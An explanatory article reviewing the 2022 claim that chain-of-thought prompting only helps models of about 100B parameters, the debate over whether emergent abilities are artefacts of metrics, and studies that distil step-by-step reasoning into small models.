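# Chain-of-thought prompting as an emergent ability of scale, and the challenges to that claim

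## The 2022 finding that chain-of-thought prompting needs a large model

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of a text from what came before. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it learns. Researchers usually give a model's size as its parameter count, so an "8B" model has 8 billion parameters. To use a model, a person writes a prompt, which the model continues. In standard prompting, which became popular with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, the prompt contains a few questions with only their final answers, followed by a new question. The model follows the pattern to answer the new question, without further training.

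Chain-of-thought prompting changes only the example answers in a prompt. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, illustrated the method with an example question about how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. A standard prompt gives only the answer, 11. A chain-of-thought prompt first shows the steps: Roger started with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. Both prompts end with a new question, about how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. With the standard prompt, the model incorrectly answered 27. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Those written steps are its chain of thought. A model's chain-of-thought gain is its accuracy with chain-of-thought prompts minus its accuracy with standard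 prompts.

In 2022, researchers at Google reported that chain-of-thought prompting "only yields performance gains when used with models of ∼100B parameters" and that it lowers the accuracy of most models under 10B. They called it an emergent ability of scale, meaning roughly one that small models lack and large models have. Wei and Zhou (2022) gave the same figure to general readers in *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought*, and *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) still repeats it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also says that the model must be large enough, but adds that the size required is getting smaller.

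The 2022 experiments prompted existing models without training them further, so they did not test whether a small model can learn to reason in steps if trained to do so.

### The experiment

Wei and colleagues tested five existing model families without modifying them. Three were from Google: LaMDA, built for dialogue, at 422M (million), 2B (billion), 8B, 68B and 137B parameters; PaLM at 8B, 62B and 540B; and UL2 at 20B. The other two were from OpenAI. They tested four GPT-3 models, which they presumed to have 350M, 1.3B, 6.7B and 175B parameters, and Codex, a model for program code, whose size they did not give.

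The tests were five sets of math word problems, five sets of commonsense questions and two toy symbol-manipulation tasks. The most important here is GSM8K, a set of multi-step grade-school math problems with 1,319 test questions. Standard prompting did worse on it than on any of the other math sets.

For the math problems, the authors wrote eight worked examples by hand, without tuning their wording. They used the same eight for every dataset except AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test, for which they took four examples from its training set. Each model generated its answer by always choosing the most probable next token, and the authors scored only the final answer. The LaMDA results are averages over five orderings of the examples, while the results for every other model come from a single ordering.

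| Model | Standard prompting, GSM8K (%) | Chain of thought, GSM8K (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 422M | 2.6 | 0.4 | −2.2 |
| LaMDA 2B | 3.6 | 1.9 | −1.7 |
| LaMDA 8B | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA 68B | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 350M | 2.2 | 0.5 | −1.7 |
| GPT-3 1.3B | 2.4 | 0.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 175B | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
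| PaLM 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |
| UL2 20B | 4.1 | 4.4 | +0.3 |
| Codex | 19.7 | 63.1 | +43.4 |

On GSM8K, every model under 10 billion parameters did worse with chain-of-thought prompting and every model known to be larger did better, though UL2 gained only 0.3 points, or about four questions. As PaLM's parameter count grew nearly seventyfold, its score rose from 4.9% to 17.9% with standard prompting and from 4.1% to 56.9% with chain of thought. That last score beat the previous best of 55%, which came from a GPT-3 model trained further on such problems and a second model that ranked its solutions.

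Wei et al. also tested which parts of the prompt improved accuracy, mostly on LaMDA 137B. When the examples showed only an equation before the answer, accuracy on GSM8K was 5.4%, slightly below the 6.5% of standard prompting. To test whether the extra text helps simply by giving the model more computation, they had it write a row of dots as long as the equation, and accuracy was 6.4%. Putting the reasoning after the answer gave 6.1%. Only reasoning in words before the answer helped, raising accuracy to 14.3%. Worked examples by two other co-authors did as well or better (15.5% and 17.6%), and a terser style still reached 11.1%.

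These checks all used LaMDA 137B or PaLM 540B. The finding that small models do worse with chain-of-thought prompting therefore rests on one set of worked examples per task, and the wording of examples can matter a great deal. On the coin-flip task, LaMDA 137B scored 99.6% with one person's examples and 71.4% with another's. In a preliminary trial on reversing a list of five items, two co-authors could not write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. Nobody ran a comparable search for prompts that work with an 8B model.

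### Why small models did worse, according to the authors

Wei and colleagues found that the smaller models produced "fluent but illogical" chains of thought.

Small models failed at toy symbol tasks. In one task, the model must join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" becomes "yn". The worked examples show every step, and the model only has to repeat those steps with new letters. LaMDA 8B still got only 11.5% of two-word names right.

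Small models are also weak at plain arithmetic. The authors cited earlier work on GPT-3 for this, and their own results support it. When they used a program to redo the arithmetic in each chain of thought and carry the corrected numbers forward, the accuracy of UL2, a 20B model, rose from 12.5% to 28.3% on SVAMP and from 19.1% to 42.7% on MAWPS, two sets of easier word problems, but only from 4.4% to 6.9% on the harder GSM8K. On the easier problems, then, many of UL2's chains had sensible equations with arithmetic errors rather than illogical reasoning.

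Small models often gave no answer that could be scored, because they repeated themselves or never reached a conclusion. This seems to have lowered some scores substantially. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-3 350M scored 0.9% with chain of thought, where random guessing would score about 50%. On AQuA, which has five options per question, LaMDA 422M fell from 23.5% to 8.3%, well below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores that low suggest that most outputs contained no usable answer. In the first version of the paper, Wei and colleagues said that on GSM8K they marked any output without the phrase "The answer is" as wrong. Even the 137B model used that form only 80% of the time; after further training on GSM8K problems, it followed the format of its training data 98% of the time. They gave no such rate for the small models. Some of the drop in the table therefore comes from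 failure to finish in the required form rather than from bad reasoning, but the published scores do not separate the two.

To see which errors a larger model fixes, the authors examined 45 wrong answers by PaLM 62B. They classed 20 as misunderstandings of the question, 18 as chains with one step missing and 7 as other errors, such as invented facts and repetition. In one problem, someone cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, whereas PaLM 540B first converted the feet to 48 inches and got 8. The 540B model fixed 22 of the 45 errors, including 12 of the 18 missing steps but only 6 of the 20 misunderstandings. The sample is small, and the authors themselves called the categories coarse. Both models also gain heavily from chain of thought on GSM8K, so the comparison is relevant to why a model that already benefits improves further with size, but hardly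 to why an 8B model does worse with chain of thought.

### The claim against the paper's own tables

The statement about models under 10B parameters holds up well on arithmetic. Six LaMDA and GPT-3 models of that size each took five arithmetic tests, and chain-of-thought prompting scored lower than standard prompting in 29 of the 30 comparisons. On the commonsense tests, it lowered the same models' scores in 17 comparisons, raised them in 11 and made no difference in 2. A couple of those gains start from a baseline of 0.0% on yes-or-no questions, which must be a formatting failure.

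The authors had to write "most" because PaLM 8B gained from chain-of-thought prompting on ten of the twelve tasks, counting the two symbol tasks at the length shown in the examples. On MultiArith, a set of 600 multi-step problems, its score rose from 4.2% to 15.8%, or from about 25 right answers to about 95. On sports understanding, which asks whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible, it rose from 55.1% to 75.2%. Its score on GSM8K fell from 4.9% to 4.1%, a difference of about eleven questions out of 1,319 that could easily be chance.

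The evidence for a threshold of 100B parameters is weaker, because chain-of-thought prompting also helped smaller models. PaLM 62B tripled its score on GSM8K. On MultiArith, it rose from 7.3% to 73.7%, and LaMDA 68B rose from 8.7% to 32.4%. The paper states that the ability to handle new symbols in the toy tasks appears only at 100B, but with chain of thought PaLM 62B got 85.0% of the two-word names right and LaMDA 68B got 52.0%, each up from under 7% with standard prompting.

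The paper's revision history probably explains the mismatch. For the first version, dated 28 January 2022, Wei and colleagues had only results from the LaMDA sizes and a check on the largest GPT-3. Gains were big at 137B and smaller at 68B, so "around 100B" was a fair rough description. The second version added the PaLM results but kept the sentences about 100B. The one about symbol tasks still refers to "these three tasks", although the final paper reports two.

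For a given model family and task, the tables can show the approximate crossover size, at which the gain from chain-of-thought prompting turns from negative or zero to positive.

| Task | LaMDA | GPT-3 | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | between 8B and 68B | between 6.7B and 175B | between 8B and 62B |
| MultiArith | between 8B and 68B | between 6.7B and 175B | 8B or below |
| Sports understanding | between 422M and 2B | 350M or below | 8B or below |
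| Last letters, two-word names | 422M or below | no result | 8B or below |

The brackets are wide because each family has gaps between model sizes. PaLM has no model between 8B and 62B, and GPT-3 has none between 6.7B and 175B. On GSM8K, a crossover at 15B would fit all three families, while one at 100B would fit only GPT-3. The brackets also change with the task. LaMDA's crossover moves from somewhere above 8B down to the smallest model tested, though the gain on last letters, from 0.3% to 1.6%, is too small to show much of an ability. 100B is a defensible estimate of where gains on hard arithmetic become large for LaMDA, but it is too high for PaLM.

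Size does not guarantee a gain either. LaMDA 137B fell from 25.5% to 20.6% on AQuA, though this is a difference of only about a dozen answers on a 254-question test. GPT-3 175B fell from 79.5% to 73.5% on CSQA, a set of commonsense questions, and Codex lost 4.4 points there too. Wei and colleagues expected the method to help most on problems with several steps where standard prompting improves little with size. CSQA fits that description poorly, since GPT-3's score with standard prompting rises from 19.0% at 6.7B to 79.5% at 175B. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports losses in later models, on reasoning from generalisations that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". Among models that scored above 75% there without any examples, chain-of-thought prompting lowered accuracy by 11 points on average, but the effect varied widely and two versions of OpenAI's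 GPT-4o improved.

The GPT-3 rows also differ in more than size. The model in the 175B row is text-davinci-002. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), OpenAI built it on code-davinci-002, whose training data included billions of lines of program code. Code-davinci-002 is also the model in the Codex row, so the two largest gains among OpenAI's models come from closely related models. The original GPT-3 had no such training on code, and *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) links training on code to better reasoning. The first version of the paper by Wei and colleagues provides a rough control. They ran the original GPT-3 at its full 175B and called its results comparable with those of LaMDA 137B, which then scored 14.8% on GSM8K. The later model, nominally the same size, scored 46.9%. Much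 of the 31-point gain in the 175B row may therefore be due more to training than to parameter count.

Wei and colleagues raised a related caution about their result, noting that scale is often conflated with other factors, "such as amount of training compute". A larger model needs more computation for every word it trains on, so if PaLM 62B and PaLM 8B were trained on the same amount of text, the larger one also received nearly eight times the computation. The researchers did not vary model size and computation separately, and they left it to later work to find which properties of the training data, the architecture and the training objective produce the ability.

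## What "emergent" means and whether the choice of metric explains the threshold

The term "emergent ability" comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), another paper by some of the same researchers. The paper uses it for an ability that "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and that nobody could predict by extending the trend from the smaller ones. On a graph of accuracy against model size, the line stays near random guessing and then climbs. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey, gives three-digit addition as an example: a 6B model got 1% of the sums right, a 13B model 8% and a 175B model 80%.

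The emergence paper also calls a technique emergent if it makes no difference, or does harm, until the model is large enough. *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Wei and Tay, 2022) uses chain-of-thought prompting as its example. A technique is emergent when the accuracy curve with it crosses the curve without it, rather than when a single curve rises above the level of guessing, as for an ability. Two smooth curves can cross, so chain-of-thought prompting could meet the definition without any sudden change in the models.

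The emergence paper is imprecise about where the curves cross. Its text puts the crossing at 10²³ arithmetic operations of training, or about 100B parameters. Its table of thresholds lists 68B for LaMDA on math word problems, at 1.3 × 10²³ operations, and 62B for PaLM on StrategyQA, so the "100B" in the text looks like LaMDA's 68B rounded up. The same table gives 175B for chain-of-thought prompting without worked examples, and only 40M for a related method that trains a model to write out intermediate results. Wei and colleagues did not regard any of these thresholds as fixed, and expected better data and training methods to bring some abilities to smaller models.

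The dispute over emergence matters for safety because, if abilities can appear without warning as models grow, dangerous ones might too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, raises a similar concern about a single training run, since tests partway through offer limited assurance about the finished model. Test results also depend on the prompt. Chain-of-thought prompting roughly tripled PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K with no change to the model, and Wei and colleagues concluded that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. An evaluator who finds no dangerous ability using bare questions may therefore have missed one that a different prompt would reveal.

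### The objection that metrics create the jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the reported jumps come from how researchers score the answers. They used "emergent" to mean a change that is both sharp and unpredictable, which is a stricter test than two curves crossing.

1. As the models in a family get larger, their average error at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) falls smoothly. For illustration, they suppose that a model with N parameters has an error of (N/c)ᵅ, where c is a positive constant and α a negative one.
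2. The probability p of getting one token right is then exp(−(N/c)ᵅ), which rises smoothly towards 1.
3. Many tests use exact match, which gives full credit for the correct answer and none for anything else. If the answer is L tokens long and errors are independent, accuracy is about pᴸ.
4. Accuracy therefore stays low for much of the rise in p and then climbs steeply. For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises accuracy from 3% to 17% to 59%.

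If a researcher instead counts the wrong tokens in the same outputs, the expected number is about L(1 − p), which falls from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5 with no jump.

Multiple-choice tests produce jumps in a different way. With two options, a model whose confidence in the right one rises from 49% to 51% goes from no credit to full credit. The Brier score, which for a two-way question is the squared gap between 1 and the probability given to the right option, barely changes (0.26 to 0.24). Small tests add to the problem, because a model that can solve one problem in a thousand will probably score zero on a hundred of them and appear to lack the ability. Wide gaps between the model sizes tested then hide how performance rises with scale.

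Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that errors on different tokens are not independent. They used the formula only to reproduce the general shape of the published curves, then tested the idea in three ways.

Schaeffer et al. first tested GPT-3 on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Scored by exact match, performance showed the familiar jump with model size when answers had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test problems, even the smallest models did better than chance on exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as expected if the chance of getting a whole answer right is pᴸ, where p is the chance of getting each token right and L is the number of tokens.

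For other model families they had to work from published results, so they turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Jason Wei had listed there appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those metrics, though they pointed out that many tasks had several metrics and showed no jump under the others. LaMDA's performance jumped on some tasks under multiple-choice accuracy, but the jumps disappeared when they rescored those tasks with the Brier score.

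Finally, they deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. Networks that compress and rebuild small photographs made steadily smaller errors as they grew. Counting only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff made the ability to rebuild images seem to appear suddenly. Crediting a network only if it classified every image in a set correctly had a similar effect.

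Berti and colleagues think this evidence is weaker than it looks. They find edit distance an odd measure of arithmetic because it counts 2724 as only one token away from 9724, even though the answer is wrong by 7,000. The LaMDA test covered only three tasks. They also say the cutoff for emergence was too strict in part of the BIG-Bench analysis. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of 8.5, below the cutoff of 100. Finally, they object that the graph showing better-than-chance accuracy in small models uses a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gradual.

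On that last point, the two sides are partly addressing different claims. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that steady underlying improvement produces the sharp rise in exact-match accuracy, which they did not deny. A logarithmic scale is a reasonable way to check for that steady improvement. Their conclusion was also narrower than their title. They concluded that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be artefacts, and nothing in the paper rules out real ones. They did not test chain-of-thought prompting.

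### Wei's reply, and chain of thought as a test case

Wei and colleagues had raised the same objection to their own claim a year earlier in the emergence paper, noting that exact match could make steady improvement look like a jump, especially in multi-step problems. They found this explanation incomplete, partly because performance on some classification tasks also jumps, a point Schaeffer and colleagues later answered with the Brier score. They also said that it did not explain why the quality of the intermediate steps suddenly rises above random, but whether that rise is sudden is itself disputed.

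In 2023 Jason Wei replied to the critics in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepted that some jumps vanish under softer metrics but thought that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and any rule for giving 37 partial credit would be arbitrary. Some jumps also remain when partial credit is given. In a task that involves transliterating text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, the models' error has a sharp kink even on a continuous metric.

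Wei said that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it let researchers predict the abrupt one, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Some evidence has since appeared. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that DataDecide, a 2025 project, found that metrics based on the probability of the right answer made five common benchmarks over 80% predictable from tiny training runs. None of those benchmarks measures the gain from chain-of-thought prompting.

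Wei pointed to two kinds of cases that no change of metric would smooth away: tasks on which accuracy falls with model size before rising sharply, and chain-of-thought prompting, which goes from harmful to helpful as models grow. Wei's explanation was that small models cannot sustain a long chain of reasoning and confuse themselves.

Simple arithmetic with the invented numbers in the following table helps to test this. Suppose that a problem takes four steps, that a model with a chain of thought must get all four right, that its errors are independent, and that direct answers improve slowly with model size.

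| Model (invented) | Accuracy per step | With a chain (%) | Direct answer (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.4 | 2.6 | 4 | −1.4 |
| Small | 0.5 | 6.3 | 5 | +1.3 |
| Large | 0.7 | 24.0 | 7 | +17.0 |
| Largest | 0.9 | 65.6 | 10 | +55.6 |

The columns for step accuracy and direct answers show no jumps, yet chain-of-thought prompting goes from scoring below direct answering to scoring far above it. PaLM's results on GSM8K follow a similar pattern. If every GSM8K problem took four steps, PaLM's chain-of-thought scores would correspond to step accuracies of about 45% at 8B, 74% at 62B and 87% at 540B. This is only a rough check, because real problems vary in length and real errors are not independent, but a steady improvement in single steps is enough to produce the pattern.

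Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, ran a real experiment of much the same form. Four letters sit in four boxes, the prompt lists a series of swaps, and the model must give the final arrangement. It either answers at once or writes down the arrangement after every swap. When answering at once, no model up to 14B did much better than guessing (4.2%) on problems with four or more swaps. With written steps, the fully trained models of Alibaba's Qwen3 family scored 2.7% at 0.6B, 44.7% at 1.7B, 85.0% at 4B, 69.3% at 8B and 99.7% at 14B on 24-swap problems. The dip at 8B may be due to compression, which Xin used on the larger models because of memory limits; the same compression lowered the 4B model's score by 17 points. If errors are independent, the 1.7B model gets about 96.7% of single steps right and the 4B model about 99.3%, so an improvement of less than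 three points per step nearly doubles the score on 24-swap problems.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes the general point in terms of task length. If errors are independent and equally likely at every step, a model that gets 90% of steps right has at least a 50% chance of a perfect run on tasks of up to 6 steps, and a model that gets 99% right has the same chance on tasks of up to 68.

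So the objection can explain why the gain from chain-of-thought prompting grows so steeply, but calling that steepness an illusion would be misleading. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a 2023 blog post, compares it to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height improves gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply, and clearing the hurdle is what counts in the race. A chain of thought is similar, since one wrong step can ruin the rest. The post adds that people often cannot break a task into predictable parts until they have solved it, so the sharp rise may surprise them even when every part improves smoothly.

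The change of sign is harder to attribute to the choice of metric. Any rescaling that keeps higher accuracies higher, such as taking logarithms, leaves 2.6% below 4% and 65.6% above 10%. It can change the apparent size of the gain, but not its sign or the model size at which the sign changes. Wei is right about this, but the table also shows that the sign can change without a qualitative change in the model. The smallest model in the table reasons in the same way as the largest but makes more mistakes. Chain-of-thought prompting would then be emergent in the sense that Wei and colleagues applied to techniques, but not in the sense that Schaeffer and colleagues challenged.

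A metric based on something other than final-answer accuracy could still move the crossover. It could measure how far off the wrong answers are, or the probability the model assigns to the right one. It could also accept any recognisable answer, which might help small models that reason passably but never give their answer in the required format. Giving credit for correct steps is more awkward, because a direct answer has no steps to score.

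Some wrong chains of thought would deserve partial credit. When Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA 137B's wrong chains on GSM8K, they judged 46% of them almost correct, with only a minor mistake such as a calculation error or one missing step. They did not report the same figure for LaMDA 8B. That comparison would help show whether the quality of the steps improves gradually or suddenly with scale.

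### Whether jumps survive continuous metrics

The choice of metric does not explain every jump, because several remain when researchers switch to a continuous one. Berti and colleagues describe work by Du and others, who trained models of 1.5B, 6B and 32B parameters. Performance on two multiple-choice exams still jumped when measured by the Brier score and by the probability given to the right option. Gu and others mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and found that the models' ability to learn the facts changed sharply with model size, even when measured by prediction error.

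The survey also covers contrary evidence from Sun and Wang, who found no sharp transition on any of twelve tests. They analysed the published scores of 1,186 models on six tests, including GSM8K, and of 4,569 models on six harder ones. Their sample is far larger than any in the 2022 papers, but it pools many model families. If each family's scores jump at a different model size, the average across families will look smooth.

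In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that fits neither camp. They trained 200 small models at each of several sizes to add long numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, they split into one group that handled the longer sums and another that did badly. The share of successful models grew gradually with size. Developers usually train only one model per size, so they may see either a smooth climb or a sudden jump, depending on which seeds they happen to use.

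The two groups remained when exact match was replaced with a continuous score, the model's largest error on any single token of the answer. So for an individual model, the difference between having the skill and lacking it was real. The smallest networks never succeeded, so some minimum size seems necessary, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

Training full language models hundreds of times would have taken too much compute, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, randomly reset its final layers in 80 different ways, and trained each copy on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, some copies scored near 0% because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. Copies of the 1.5B model all scored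 around 25% or higher. The split in the smaller model also appeared in a continuous measure of error. Much of this jump reflects whether a copy learned the answer format rather than how much it knew, a problem similar to that of the small models of 2022 that never produced answers that could be scored.

None of these studies measured the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. But each size of LaMDA, GPT-3 and PaLM in those tables is a single trained model, so if the gain varies with the seed as these skills do, the 2022 crossover sizes are less certain than they look. PaLM 8B did slightly worse on GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting, but might have done slightly better if it had been trained with a different seed.

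## Small models trained to write out their reasoning

Small models that do worse with a chain-of-thought prompt might still benefit from writing out steps if they were trained to do it well. Researchers test this by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further on chosen examples. The fairest test is to fine-tune two copies of a model on the same questions, one with worked solutions and the other with only the answers. Without the second copy, researchers couldn't tell whether an improvement came from the worked solutions or just from practice on that kind of question.

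### Experiments from 2021

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021), which introduced GSM8K, compared training on written solutions with training on final answers alone. A 6B GPT-3 model fine-tuned on about 7,500 problems with solutions written by people solved 20.6% of the test problems, compared with 5.2% when it was trained to give the final answer directly. The model was about the size of the GPT-3 6.7B that did worse with chain-of-thought prompting. Part of the gap is due to a calculator, which filled in the result at test time whenever the model marked a calculation the way the training solutions did. The model trained to answer directly could not use it.

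In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) had models write intermediate results in a "scratchpad". To add 29 and 57, the model first writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86. They fine-tuned models of 2M to 1B parameters on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits. Models trained on the answers alone failed at every size. Models trained with scratchpads succeeded if they were large enough, and Wei and colleagues put this threshold at 40M parameters in their emergence paper. On 9- and 10-digit sums, the scratchpad models improved steadily with size, while the answer-only models failed completely.

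A size threshold therefore remained after training, but it was 2,500 times smaller than 100B. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of training, since long addition follows one fixed procedure, whereas a word problem requires the model to work out which calculations to do.

Training a large model to write out its reasoning doesn't always help either. Nye and colleagues fine-tuned a 137B model on 374 short programming tasks to predict what Python code would output. The model got 5% right when trained to trace the code line by line and 10% when trained to predict the output directly. The researchers attributed the low score to the small number of examples, and training on traces of additional programs improved performance considerably.

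### Learning from a larger model's solutions

Writing thousands of solutions by hand is expensive, so in late 2022 several groups had large models write them instead. In this method, called distillation, a small "student" model learns from the output of a large "teacher". Magister, Mallinson and colleagues did this in three steps in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (2022).

1. The teacher, PaLM 540B, reads eight worked examples and then a training question together with its correct answer, and writes a chain of thought.
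2. The researchers discard every chain that ends in a wrong answer.
3. They fine-tune the student, a version of Google's T5 model, to produce the chain and the answer when given the question.

Showing the teacher the answer raised its accuracy on the GSM8K training problems from 60% to 79%, which left 5,337 usable chains out of 6,725. The researchers read a sample and found that most of the benefit came from chains in which the teacher had repaired a missing or wrong step, rather than from chains that attached the right answer to bad reasoning.

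The largest student, with 11B parameters, scored 21.99% on GSM8K, against a baseline of 8.11%. The paper's methods section describes the baseline as a T5 fine-tuned on the original targets, but a table caption describes it as a T5 without fine-tuning. It was almost certainly trained on answers alone, because the same table lists 6,725 training examples for it and another table has a separate column for a model trained on the human-written solutions. If so, training on written steps nearly tripled accuracy. A 220M-parameter T5 trained to write chains of thought matched the 11B baseline. When a program corrected the arithmetic in the 11B student's chains, its score rose to 38.21%, which was still well below its teacher's 56.9%. The increase shows that many of the student's wrong answers came from calculation errors.

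Li, Hessel and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, worked with even smaller students, of 125M to 1.3B parameters. They used three multiple-choice tests: CSQA, the commonsense questions from the 2022 experiments; QuaRel, on comparisons such as which of two surfaces is rougher; and OpenBookQA, on elementary science. Before training, the 1.3B model scored 17.9%, 39.6% and 12.6% with chain-of-thought prompts, where guessing would give 20%, 50% and 25%. They then trained it on up to 30 chains per question from OpenAI's code-davinci-002. The student improved greatly, and it beat a copy trained on answers alone on all three tests. Human judges who compared its chains with those of the far larger text-davinci-002 showed no significant preference. Unlike the student, its teacher code-davinci-002 did worse on all three tests when it wrote a single chain than when it answered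 directly.

With one chain per question instead of 30, the student scored 50.0% on OpenBookQA, below the 60.2% of the copy trained on answers. Some of the advantage of 30 chains may therefore come from having more text to learn from.

The results are less consistent in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022), by Ho, Schmid and Yun. Their teacher was text-davinci-002, which they told to think step by step, without worked examples. At 6.7B parameters, students trained on its reasoning did better than students trained on answers on 7 of 12 tasks and worse on 5. In *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models* (2025), Do, Doddipatla and Knill trained a 1.8B model to match the token probabilities of a 7B one, with and without written reasoning in the training text. They tested it on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks from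 BIG-Bench.

| Study | Student | Test | Trained on answers alone (%) | Trained on reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | GPT-3 6B | GSM8K | 5.2 | 20.6 |
| Magister and colleagues | T5 11B | GSM8K | 8.1 | 22.0 |
| Magister and colleagues | T5 11B | StrategyQA | 68.1 | 67.2 |
| Ho and colleagues | GPT-3 6.7B | GSM8K | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Ho and colleagues | GPT-3 6.7B | MultiArith | 15.0 | 33.3 |
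| Ho and colleagues | GPT-3 6.7B | CSQA | 76.2 | 56.8 |
| Li and colleagues | OPT 1.3B | CSQA | 63.0 | 67.0 |
| Li and colleagues | OPT 1.3B | QuaRel | 59.0 | 83.8 |
| Li and colleagues | OPT 1.3B | OpenBookQA | 60.2 | 67.0 |
| Do and colleagues | Qwen 1.8B | BIG-Bench Hard | 23.1 | 24.4 |

Magister and colleagues report in their text a rise to 71.98% on StrategyQA, but their table gives that score to a student trained on the human-written reasoning included in the dataset. Training on PaLM's chains left the student slightly below the baseline. The researchers suggest that a small model lacks the facts these questions require, and that written steps cannot supply them.

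In the experiment by Ho and colleagues, the gain on GSM8K was about eight questions. Their teacher solved only 40% of the test problems, so the filter probably discarded most of the training set, and their student had no calculator. On CSQA the teacher scored 61.8%, well below the student trained on answers alone, so its reasoning was a poor example to learn from. More chains per question helped here too. On SVAMP, the student's score rose from 12.7% with one chain to 30.3% with 64, above the 20.7% scored by the student trained on answers alone.

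The last row is the weakest evidence of a benefit. Do and colleagues saved a copy of the model every thousand training steps and reported the best score that any copy got on the test itself. Selecting the best score this way could easily produce a difference of 1.3 points.

### What specialising costs

Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, used distillation to directly challenge the idea of emergence suggested by the flat, near-zero GSM8K scores of the small GPT-3 models. They had code-davinci-002 write 40 solutions to each of about 7,000 training problems and kept about 130,000 that reached the right answer. They then trained FlanT5, a version of T5 already fine-tuned to follow instructions, on these solutions.

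| Student | GSM8K before (%) | GSM8K after (%) | BIG-Bench Hard before (%) | BIG-Bench Hard after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5 250M | 3.0 | 13.4 | 25.9 | 0.1 |
| FlanT5 760M | 6.9 | 20.2 | 30.9 | 0.3 |
| FlanT5 3B | 13.5 | 22.4 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| FlanT5 11B | 16.1 | 27.1 | 41.8 | 0.0 |

(All scores are with chain of thought.)

After Fu and colleagues trained small models to write out their reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size, without a jump. The same happened with the original T5, which had scored under 2% before training at every size they listed. They concluded that chain of thought "may not be an emergent ability". Their result is a good argument against a flat curve, but the 2022 claim was about the gain from writing steps compared with answering directly. Fu and colleagues compared each model with itself before this training, not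 with a copy trained on answers alone, so their curves do not show where that gain begins.

The last column shows the loss of general ability. The paper's explanation is that a large model has the capacity to be good at many things, while a small one must give up general ability to get good at one. I wouldn't take the zeros to mean that the models lost all ability to reason, though.

BIG-Bench Hard includes many multiple-choice questions, on which guessing alone would score well above zero, so the trained students had probably stopped giving answers in a recognisable form. Without chain of thought, the 11B student still scored 19.6%, down from 47.4%. Fu and colleagues did not specialise a very large model in the same way, so the loss may be due as much to training only on math problems as to the size of the student. The student models that Do and colleagues trained on 1,060 kinds of task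 improved on BIG-Bench Hard on average.

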